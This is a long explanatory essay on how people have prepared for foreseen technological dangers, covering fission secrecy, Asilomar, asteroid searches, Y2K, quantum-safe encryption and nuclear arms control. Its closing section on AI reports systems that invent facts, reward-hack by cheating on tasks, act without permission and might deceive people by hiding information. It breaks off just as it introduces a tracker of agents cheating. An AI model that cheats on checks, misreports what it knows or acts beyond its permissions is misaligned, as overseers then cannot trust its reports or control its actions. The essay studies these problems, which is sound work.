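| Getting little feedback along the way | 10 |
| Needing a complicated prediction | 5 |
| Facing a new kind of threat | 3 |
| Facing a severe threat | 2 |
| Having little support from other scientists | 2 |
| Choosing a solution with no other use | 2 |

The score measures how hard the preparation was, not whether it worked.

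Six of the cases concerned war: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal, the Moscow–Washington hotline, the supposed missile gap, American civil defence and Switzerland's mountain fortifications. Five concerned natural hazards: solar storms, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima tsunami, a Nordic seed bank and a fungus that kills banana plants. Three concerned computers: Y2K, a conference on quantum-safe encryption and a software project to develop it. The rest were antibiotic resistance, Clair Patterson's work on lead, an American nuclear waste store, English reforms of the 1800s, the book *The Population Bomb* and preparations for a religious apocalypse.

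The researcher found no clear example of what he was looking for. The cases averaged 5.6 out of 10, and none scored higher than the 7.24 given to the physicist Leo Szilard, whom the group already knew about. AI Impacts thought six cases deserved a closer look and describes five: antibiotic resistance, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quantum-safe software, solar storms and the banana fungus. People also had more feedback than he expected. The Swiss, for example, could learn from other countries' wars.

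Antibiotic resistance probably shouldn't be the top-scoring new case. AI Impacts believed that Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning came more than 20 years before anyone documented resistance to penicillin, but Mary Barber was finding resistant bacteria in London patients in 1946. The survey's formula gives 9.6 points for acting 20 years ahead and 2.75 for acting with no time to spare. Correcting this would cut the case's overall score from 7.1 to about 4.

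### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933. This was five years before scientists discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, and 12 years before the United States dropped an atomic bomb (Bernstein, *Leo Szilard*, 1987). In a chain reaction, a neutron makes an atom release further neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. If two neutrons from each split uranium atom go on to split others, 80 doublings will split about a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second.

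In 1934 Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, which summarises a study Katja Grace did for the institute, says it isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and that the patent did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that Szilard was hoping for official funding. Wellerstein doesn't blame the British for ignoring him, because the patent assumed a kind of reaction that nobody had yet observed.

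After German scientists split uranium in December 1938, Szilard tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing work on chain reactions. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the effort through letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first answered "Nuts!" But in March 1939, after he and Szilard had separately confirmed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, Fermi agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it.

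That left Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement. As far as he knew, only two refugees were behind it. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. The French also feared losing credit for their discoveries and, with it, money for research on nuclear power. They had read a mistaken press report that a team in Washington had already published the main result. In early April they cabled that they would publish.

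In their paper, published on 22 April 1939, they estimated that each split atom released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The secrecy effort did better in 1940, once war had started. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that suggested a route to plutonium. In June, without government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what the journals could print.

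One of the secrets was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow them down. German physicists decided that graphite wouldn't work and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This seems less likely given the calculation by Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, that the best German graphite contained two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the American kinds Fermi tested. The Americans made theirs from unusually pure petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. The Germans might have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have had to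 make it.

Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Szilard's best-known act, the letter to President Roosevelt written with Albert Einstein, may have mattered even less. According to Wellerstein, a British report in 1941 did much more to start the American bomb programme.

### The Asilomar meeting

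In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about a planned experiment. Berg's laboratory wanted to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. Pollack worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and put off part of the work.

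By 1973 biologists could combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments, and apparently everyone did. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed, with a few prominent dissenters, to resume the experiments under strict rules.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments needed safer laboratories, and the safest had airlocks and showers on the way out. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that some experiments also required weakened *E. coli*, of which only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. But a litre of dense culture holds about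 a trillion bacteria, so a spill could still leave 10,000 alive, and the weakened strains later proved hardier than scientists had believed.

Some people did not trust scientists to regulate themselves. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a complete ban, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). But Congress never passed a law on the subject, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as experiments went ahead without trouble.

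The danger seems to have been close to zero. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Researchers also discovered that genes move between species in nature, which made the new combinations seem less unnatural. Experts still disagree about whether scientists in 1975 should have known the risk was so low. But even a small chance of releasing a new cancer-causing germ could justify a seven-month pause.

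If the danger had been real, the rules might only have delayed a disaster. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the rate. The precautions would halve the number of stomach aches caused by a mild organism, but they would delay the harm by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation. Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped the research for good on suspicion alone, because they badly wanted to continue and feared outside regulation.

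The Asilomar meeting improved ordinary laboratory safety, which had been poor. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it wrote the rules, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that researchers sucked up virus cultures by mouth through a tube with only a cotton plug for protection. But the meeting dealt with experiments that scientists already wanted to do, so it isn't an example of acting decades ahead.

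### Finding dangerous asteroids

Asteroids are probably the clearest case of people reducing a global danger before it has killed anyone in modern times, though they aren't a technological hazard. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set itself ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. It reached the goal slightly late, around 2010. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

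Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. Astronomers think there are about 25,000 of these, and by 2025 they had found a little under half. Congress set the deadline long before it paid for NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that would make the 90% target achievable. NASA plans to launch it in 2027. Asteroids smaller than 140 metres can also hurt people. In February 2013 one about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Nobody had detected it beforehand, because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

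Finding an asteroid early makes it much easier to deflect. If a spacecraft changes its speed by one centimetre per second, the asteroid will be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would have been after 20 years, which is nearly the Earth's radius. With two years' notice the push would have to be ten times as strong. (The way orbits work usually makes the shift larger, but early pushes still help most.)

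NASA tested the method on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened each orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA's minimum for success was 73 seconds. The change was so much larger mainly because debris flying off the surface added to the push. The amount of debris depends on what an asteroid is made of, so the same spacecraft might push another one much less. DART cost about $325 million.

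### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. The American programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but few organisations did much until the mid-1990s.

Estimates of worldwide spending on Y2K repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion, of which the United States spent roughly $100 billion. Not much went wrong when the year changed to 2000. The American military lost images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

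Critics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than others on fixing the Year 2000 bug and also had few problems. Many small businesses in richer countries did nothing and were fine. The Australian economist John Quiggin has argued that most organisations should have repaired only their most important systems and waited to see which of the others failed.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it looks. Countries that spent little generally relied less on computers. They also got some of the benefit of other countries' spending, because they used a lot of American and European software that its makers had already fixed, and they started late, when tools and experience were plentiful. The small businesses are better evidence for the critics, though they too relied on repairs by banks, power companies and software suppliers.

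Quiggin's argument depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose a repair costs $1,000 and one system in 20 would otherwise fail. Repairing all 20 costs $20,000, so waiting is cheaper if a failure costs less than that. A failure would probably cost less than that for a shop's address list but more for a bank's payment system. Failures would also have cost more than usual if thousands of organisations had needed the same programmers in the same week.

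The Y2K fault was certainly real, since some shop tills were already crashing in the late 1990s when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. So people probably averted a real danger, but spent more than they needed to. Y2K was also much easier than Szilard's problem, as AI Impacts notes, because programmers could deal with it fairly late. They knew exactly what was wrong, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.

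### Two attempts in progress

Life on Earth uses molecules of a particular handedness, such as the left-handed amino acids in proteins and the right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, and biologists might one day build a bacterium from them. Thirty-eight scientists warned against this in the journal *Science* in December 2024. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

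The group of 38 thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. Some of its members had been working towards them and gave up that goal. This is the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when stopping is easy but there is little evidence, and in this case nobody can safely get the decisive evidence by experiment. Mirror bacteria might starve, since many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and engineers could adapt a bacterium to live on those. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and the group doesn't want to ban them. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins, would help make such drugs and would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

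The move to new encryption is much further along. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. No such machine exists yet, but spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once one does. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline in a simple form. There is a problem if

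x + y > z

where x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years it takes to switch to safe encryption, and z is how many years remain before someone builds the computer. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to switch, it is already too late unless the computer is at least 25 years away.

The American standards agency, NIST, asked for new quantum-safe methods in 2016 and invited everyone to attack the candidates. The invitation proved worthwhile in 2022, when two Belgian researchers broke one of the more promising candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used quantum-safe encryption to keep its contents secret. But the digital signatures that prove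 a website is genuine have hardly begun to change.

The time left may be shrinking. In 2019 a Google researcher, Craig Gidney, and a colleague estimated that breaking a common type of encryption key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million. In March 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for its own switch, while the American and British governments are aiming for 2035. The European Union has asked its members to begin switching by the end of 2026 and to protect their most sensitive systems by 2030.

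### What the partial successes have in common

| Case | Did people know how the harm would happen? | Date or target | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Partly | None | A few laboratories |
| Asilomar | No, they were guessing | None | Laboratories, mostly with one funder |
| Asteroids | Yes | 90% of those over 1 km | Mainly NASA |
| Y2K | Yes | 1 January 2000 | Millions of computer owners |
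| Mirror bacteria | Plausibly, but untested | None | A few laboratories |
| Quantum-safe encryption | Yes | Official deadlines up to 2035 | A few software makers, then nearly everyone |

The asteroid search and the Y2K repairs have the best claims to success. In both cases, people knew how the harm would happen and could measure how much work remained. NASA could compare the number of asteroids it had found with the estimated total, and a company could count its unrepaired programs.

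It also helps if few people are involved, but how much depends on whether all of them have to cooperate. Suppose each laboratory has a 90% chance of keeping a secret. Six laboratories will all keep it 53% of the time (0.9⁶), but 30 will only 4% of the time. In 1939 one refusal ruined Szilard's plan. With Y2K, by contrast, fixing 90% of the important systems would have prevented most of the damage, and each owner had a selfish reason to fix its own.

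Small fields are also easier to organise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which scientists or companies restrained themselves, and found only six. Self-restraint seemed more likely when the field was small, the danger was vivid, journals and respected scientists supported the effort, and the government might otherwise step in. Asilomar met all of these conditions, and research on mirror life meets most of them for now. But every laboratory able to make a mirror bacterium would have to refrain from doing so, and the number of such laboratories will grow as the techniques get cheaper.

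## Which conditions separate success from failure?

The asteroid search and the Y2K repairs shared some advantages, and several researchers have tried to derive general rules from such patterns. They started from quite different cases, but their rules overlap enough to suggest a short list of conditions for solving a problem. The list fits seven well-known cases fairly well, though it would have been much less useful when the first warnings came.

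### Three rules for technological fixes

In the 1960s the American physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the phrase "technological fix" for an invention that gets round a social problem. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces the idea to an older story that engineers liked to tell about streetcars. In the story, passengers kept falling off crowded running boards despite laws and policing, so engineers built streetcars with doors that closed. Weinberg recommended safer cars, which saved lives, and cigarette filters, which mostly failed to, partly because smokers inhaled more deeply.

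In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for telling which problems a technology can fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, quotes them. In simpler words, they are:

1. The technology itself must contain most of what it takes to solve the problem.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
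3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standard technique that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works reliably even in what they called a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. A reading method depends much more on the teacher, the school and the child's home. The results of vaccination are also easy to see. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in its worst year, in the early 1950s, and none by 2000. Vaccine makers have spent more than two hundred years improving the same basic technique. But educators still disagree about how to teach reading, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching methods had become more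 effective over a century.

The contrast is a little too sharp. There is good evidence that teaching children the sounds letters make helps them read, though schools still have to train every teacher to do it. Researchers have known the cause of AIDS since the 1980s but still have no vaccine against it, despite their experience with other vaccines. The rules seem more useful for explaining why a working fix spreads than for predicting whether anyone will find one. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) use them more modestly, as a formal procedure for screening technologies.

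Sarewitz and Nelson also noticed that a good fix lets people keep their different values and interests. For example, a catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust whether or not the driver cares about smog.

### Knowing about a risk and controlling it

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson asks whether people know enough about a risk and whether they have the power to control it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Nobody can predict every way a nuclear plant or an airliner might fail. But skilled organisations run them, and almost nobody objects to strict safety rules, so engineers can add several layers of protection without knowing which one they will need.

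With ordinary pollution, people usually understand the harm but are slow to control it. Parson writes that campaigners often fail in their first one or two attempts. As cars and factories multiply, it gets harder to claim that the harm is trivial, and inventors show that cleaner methods are affordable. He counts this pattern as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay, because some damage could become irreversible before adequate rules are in place.

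Parson finds that new kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people behave, and technologies with vague names are all hard to manage. "Nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology" each cover so many activities that a single rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Parson is unsure how to interpret cases where the research itself posed the danger. Experts assessed the risks of the first gene-splicing experiments and of new particle colliders, scientists went ahead, and no disaster followed. He says this may show good management, or that people took a dangerous gamble and were lucky.

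### Technologies that people left alone

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, his colleague at AI Impacts. In each case, people held back from a technology that promised large benefits:

- Geoengineering could cool the planet, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa's rough figures are $1–10 billion a year in costs and $1–10 trillion in benefits, but opponents have prevented even small experiments.
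- Nuclear power is illegal in some countries, and he says that safety regulation has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support those norms. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have faced penalties and lost its standing among doctors.

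He also thinks scientists have the most influence while a field is young and small. Few scientists wrote about reflecting sunlight until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, published an influential paper on it. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted. Society stood to gain a great deal, but no single company could have collected most of the benefit. People may also hold back from the wrong technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, over three times the roughly 4,000 deaths expected in the long run from Chernobyl. Yet Americans have restricted nuclear power much more tightly than coal.

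### Eight conditions and seven cases

These accounts, together with the histories of particular hazards, suggest eight conditions that help:

- **Known cause:** people know what does the harm and how.
- **Substitute:** they have another way to get the benefit, or a way to prevent the harm, at a bearable cost.
- **Measurable result:** they can tell whether the harm or its cause is shrinking.
- **Few actors:** only a small number of companies, laboratories or governments have to change.
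- **Gains:** those who must act are better off if they do.
- **Enforcement:** somebody can penalise those who don't.
- **Time:** people can act before most of the harm happens.
- **Upkeep:** somebody keeps paying and checking after public attention has moved on.

The table covers the time of the main effort to solve each problem, or the present if the problem is still unsolved. Each "yes" counts as two points and each "partly" as one.

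| Condition | Ozone, 1987–96 | Lead in US petrol, 1973–86 | Asbestos in Britain, 1964–99 | Climate, now | Antibiotic resistance, now | Aviation, since 1974 | Y2K, 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable result | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
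| Few actors | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gains | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Time | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Upkeep | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Points out of 16 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Outcome | Recovering | Solved late | Banned late, still killing | Unsolved | Unsolved | Far safer | Solved on time |

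Several of these scores are debatable. Climate change gets "partly" for gains because solar panels now pay for themselves in many places, but Barrett would probably say "no", since each country still does better by leaving the costly cuts to others. Scott Adams would give lead and asbestos a "yes" for time, because people had decades of notice. They get a "no" here because both were harming people throughout those decades.

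Y2K gets "partly" for enforcement because regulators checked banks' repairs but hardly anyone checked small businesses. It gets "yes" for upkeep because a repaired program needed very little maintenance. Asbestos gets "partly" for enforcement because Britain eventually banned it, after decades of rules that inspectors rarely enforced.

Every case gets a "yes" for known cause, partly because the hazards chosen were ones experts had already identified, so that condition can't explain why some cases went better than others. Gains and enforcement explain the differences better. The four cases with at least 12 points have at least a "partly" on both, and the other three have a "no" on at least one.

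### The same list at the time of the warning

The totals match the outcomes closely, but anyone scoring these cases already knows how they turned out. A harder test is to score a problem as it looked when people first heard about it.

In 1974 the ozone problem would have scored about eight points. CFCs had few producers, and there was plenty of time. Four conditions would have been rated "partly": the cause was still a theory, only some uses had cheap substitutes, scientists could measure CFCs in the air but not yet any loss of ozone, and the gains from protecting the ozone layer were large for the American public but not for the producers. Nobody could enforce limits, and nobody had arranged any upkeep.

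Leaded petrol would have scored about seven points in 1925. One company, the Ethyl Corporation, sold the additive, other countries already used alcohol blends, and most of the harm was still to come. Doctors knew that large doses of lead killed workers, but they couldn't measure what small doses did to children. Ethyl's whole business depended on the additive, no federal health agency had the power to ban it, and nobody had a lasting duty to monitor its effects.

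The two problems began only one point apart. Governments agreed on an ozone treaty 13 years after the warning, while the American government took 48 years to order its first cuts in lead.

Having a substitute for lead in gasoline wasn't enough in 1925, because the company that would have had to give up lead was making money from it. Having few companies involved didn't help much either. A single seller is easy to regulate, but it can also pay for most of the research and speak for the whole industry, as the Ethyl Corporation did for forty years. The Y2K repairs needed millions of owners to act, and they mostly did, because each wanted a working computer.

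Parson's categories also fit ozone and lead poorly. He lists ozone among the difficult problems because CFCs did harm in a way nobody had suspected, yet it became one of the best examples of success. Lead had been a known poison for centuries, so it looks like a familiar risk that people should have managed well. Parson could answer that he also counts a known poison as a new kind of harm if it proves dangerous at much lower doses. That would fit lead, but in 1925 nobody could have known which group it belonged in.

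### How much can seven cases show?

Seven cases are very few for testing eight conditions. Suppose none of the conditions was related to success, and each was as likely to be present as absent in every case. There would still be a 40% chance that at least one matched the outcome in six or more of the seven cases. Testing combinations is even harder, because eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways and seven cases can include at most seven of them.

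These are also famous cases, and people drew up the list after studying them. A fairer test would apply the list to hazards recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the old controversies that Allan Mazur followed up.

Favorable conditions can help solve a problem, but work on the problem can also create those conditions. The ozone treaty, for example, led to most of the substitutes for CFCs and provided the enforcement and much of the upkeep. Ozone therefore scores well in the table partly because people were already solving the problem. A low score at the start may mostly show which conditions people still have to create.

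Policy can also remove a condition for success, such as a cheap substitute. Korzekwa reports that nuclear plants became cheaper to build as the world built more of them, until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and left engineers with fewer plants to learn from. Otherwise, nuclear power might have been a cheaper substitute for coal by the time governments began to worry about the climate.

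### Nuclear weapons and the need for upkeep

Nuclear arms control is a good test of upkeep, because governments made great progress and then let much of the system lapse. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Treaties helped, but the end of the Cold War also gave both sides less reason to keep so many weapons.

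The number of warheads is a better measure of how bad a nuclear war could be than of how likely one is. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the 3/n rule, 81 years without such use are still compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year.

Governments have also limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

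New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the kind meant for long-range attack. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, though American officials thought it stayed roughly within the limits. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, these weapons had no treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

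Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The American government wants a new treaty that includes China, which has refused to join disarmament talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

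Cuts in nuclear weapons are easier to reverse than the removal of lead from petrol. American refineries had little reason to start adding lead again once new cars couldn't use it. Nuclear powers keep many of the warheads they take out of service, and the United States has about 1,930 in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of them onto bombers within days or weeks. If the United States and Russia both loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, each could nearly double its deployed arsenal, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely.

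The number of usable nuclear weapons has stopped falling. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total still fell slightly because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads.

Since the treaty expired, the Pentagon has planned to give smaller, tactical nuclear weapons a larger role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). But it may also put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that has often driven arms races.

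On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Negotiations on a successor to New START had still not begun in early December.

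## How have known problems with AI systems been handled so far?

AI developers have known for years that their systems invent facts, cheat on tasks and act without permission. None of these problems has been solved, although some companies' newest models cheat and act without permission much less often in tests than earlier ones did. Researchers disagree about whether companies will keep fixing such problems as AI becomes more capable, and whether fixing today's problems will help much with more dangerous ones.

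### The case for fixing problems as they appear

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, is one of the clearest statements of the optimistic view. Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even if the people most worried about this did nothing more to prevent it.

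Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He also expected researchers to fix the causes of those failures instead of covering up the symptoms. He gave the example of fairness, which many researchers began working on after people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought this was right because he believed the benefits outweighed the harm.

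He also expected companies to be careful because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Leaded petrol was different, because it made money for the Ethyl Corporation while the harm fell mostly on other people. But a shared danger may not be enough to make companies careful, since a company's owners and staff would bear only a tiny part of the total loss. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, rivals cut safety even when a disaster would be the worst outcome for all of them.

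Shah said that case studies of earlier technologies could change his view that AI researchers would fix problems by default. The history of aviation supports that view, while the histories of leaded petrol and asbestos count against it.

### Hidden faults, irreversible failures and speed

A dangerous fault may stay hidden. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, suggested that people might not realise an AI was deceiving them and might then release a more powerful version. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody noticed earlier systems hiding information, but admitted he had no particular argument that it couldn't happen. Another Berkeley student was more worried. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, recorded the same month, Gleave thought that several technical problems could arise without much warning and that AI researchers were paying too little attention to safety.

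The first severe failure may be irreversible, leaving nobody to learn from it. Shah answered that smaller failures would come first. These would help only if they had the same causes as the large one and people had time to act on them. He put the chance of doom at around 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he had little confidence in that number.

Even gradual progress could be too fast for governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could soon produce a century's worth of new technology in a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. But the number of AI models a company can run grows about 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI models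 did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

If technology moved ten times as fast, laws and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times its real pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. With the ozone layer, 13 years passed between the first warning and the treaty. In that time, the faster technology would go through 130 years' worth of change at today's pace.

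### What Shah thinks now

By 2026 Shah headed AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, where he worked on keeping very capable AI under control. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he still expected researchers to see many problems in advance and act on them. He thought a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals was plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but he had seen no convincing argument that it would happen by default.

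He has come closer to Forethought's view of governments. He expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, because the two are so similar, as long as companies give safety research enough computing power. Governing is a different skill, and he doubts that officials will be willing to use AI to speed it up.

According to 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks AI will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it takes over more AI research.

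### Invented facts

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the program sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks AI models hard factual questions. When a model doesn't get one right, the firm records whether it guessed or admitted that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. An earlier article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

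A model that guesses often may still answer many questions correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second of all models for factual knowledge. Suppose one model can correctly answer 70 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving about 18 false answers. Another can correctly answer only 40 and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, giving about two. Which model is more useful depends on how easily the user can check the answers.

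Many tests have encouraged guessing by counting only correct answers. If a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing, and a fifth of its guesses on the rest would be right, guessing every time raises its score from 60 to 68. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October discourages this by giving up to 10 points for correct answers and up to 5 for not guessing. The same model would get 11 points if it declined to answer the other 40 questions and 6.8 if it guessed on all of them.

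The firm also changed its questions in October, so its older rates are not directly comparable with its newer ones. But the range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers can make a model guess much less, and that some leading developers haven't done so.

### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking is AI researchers' term for a system finding a shortcut that passes a check without doing the job properly. In 2016, an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. That year, researchers listed reward hacking among the main problems in AI safety.

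Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these results:

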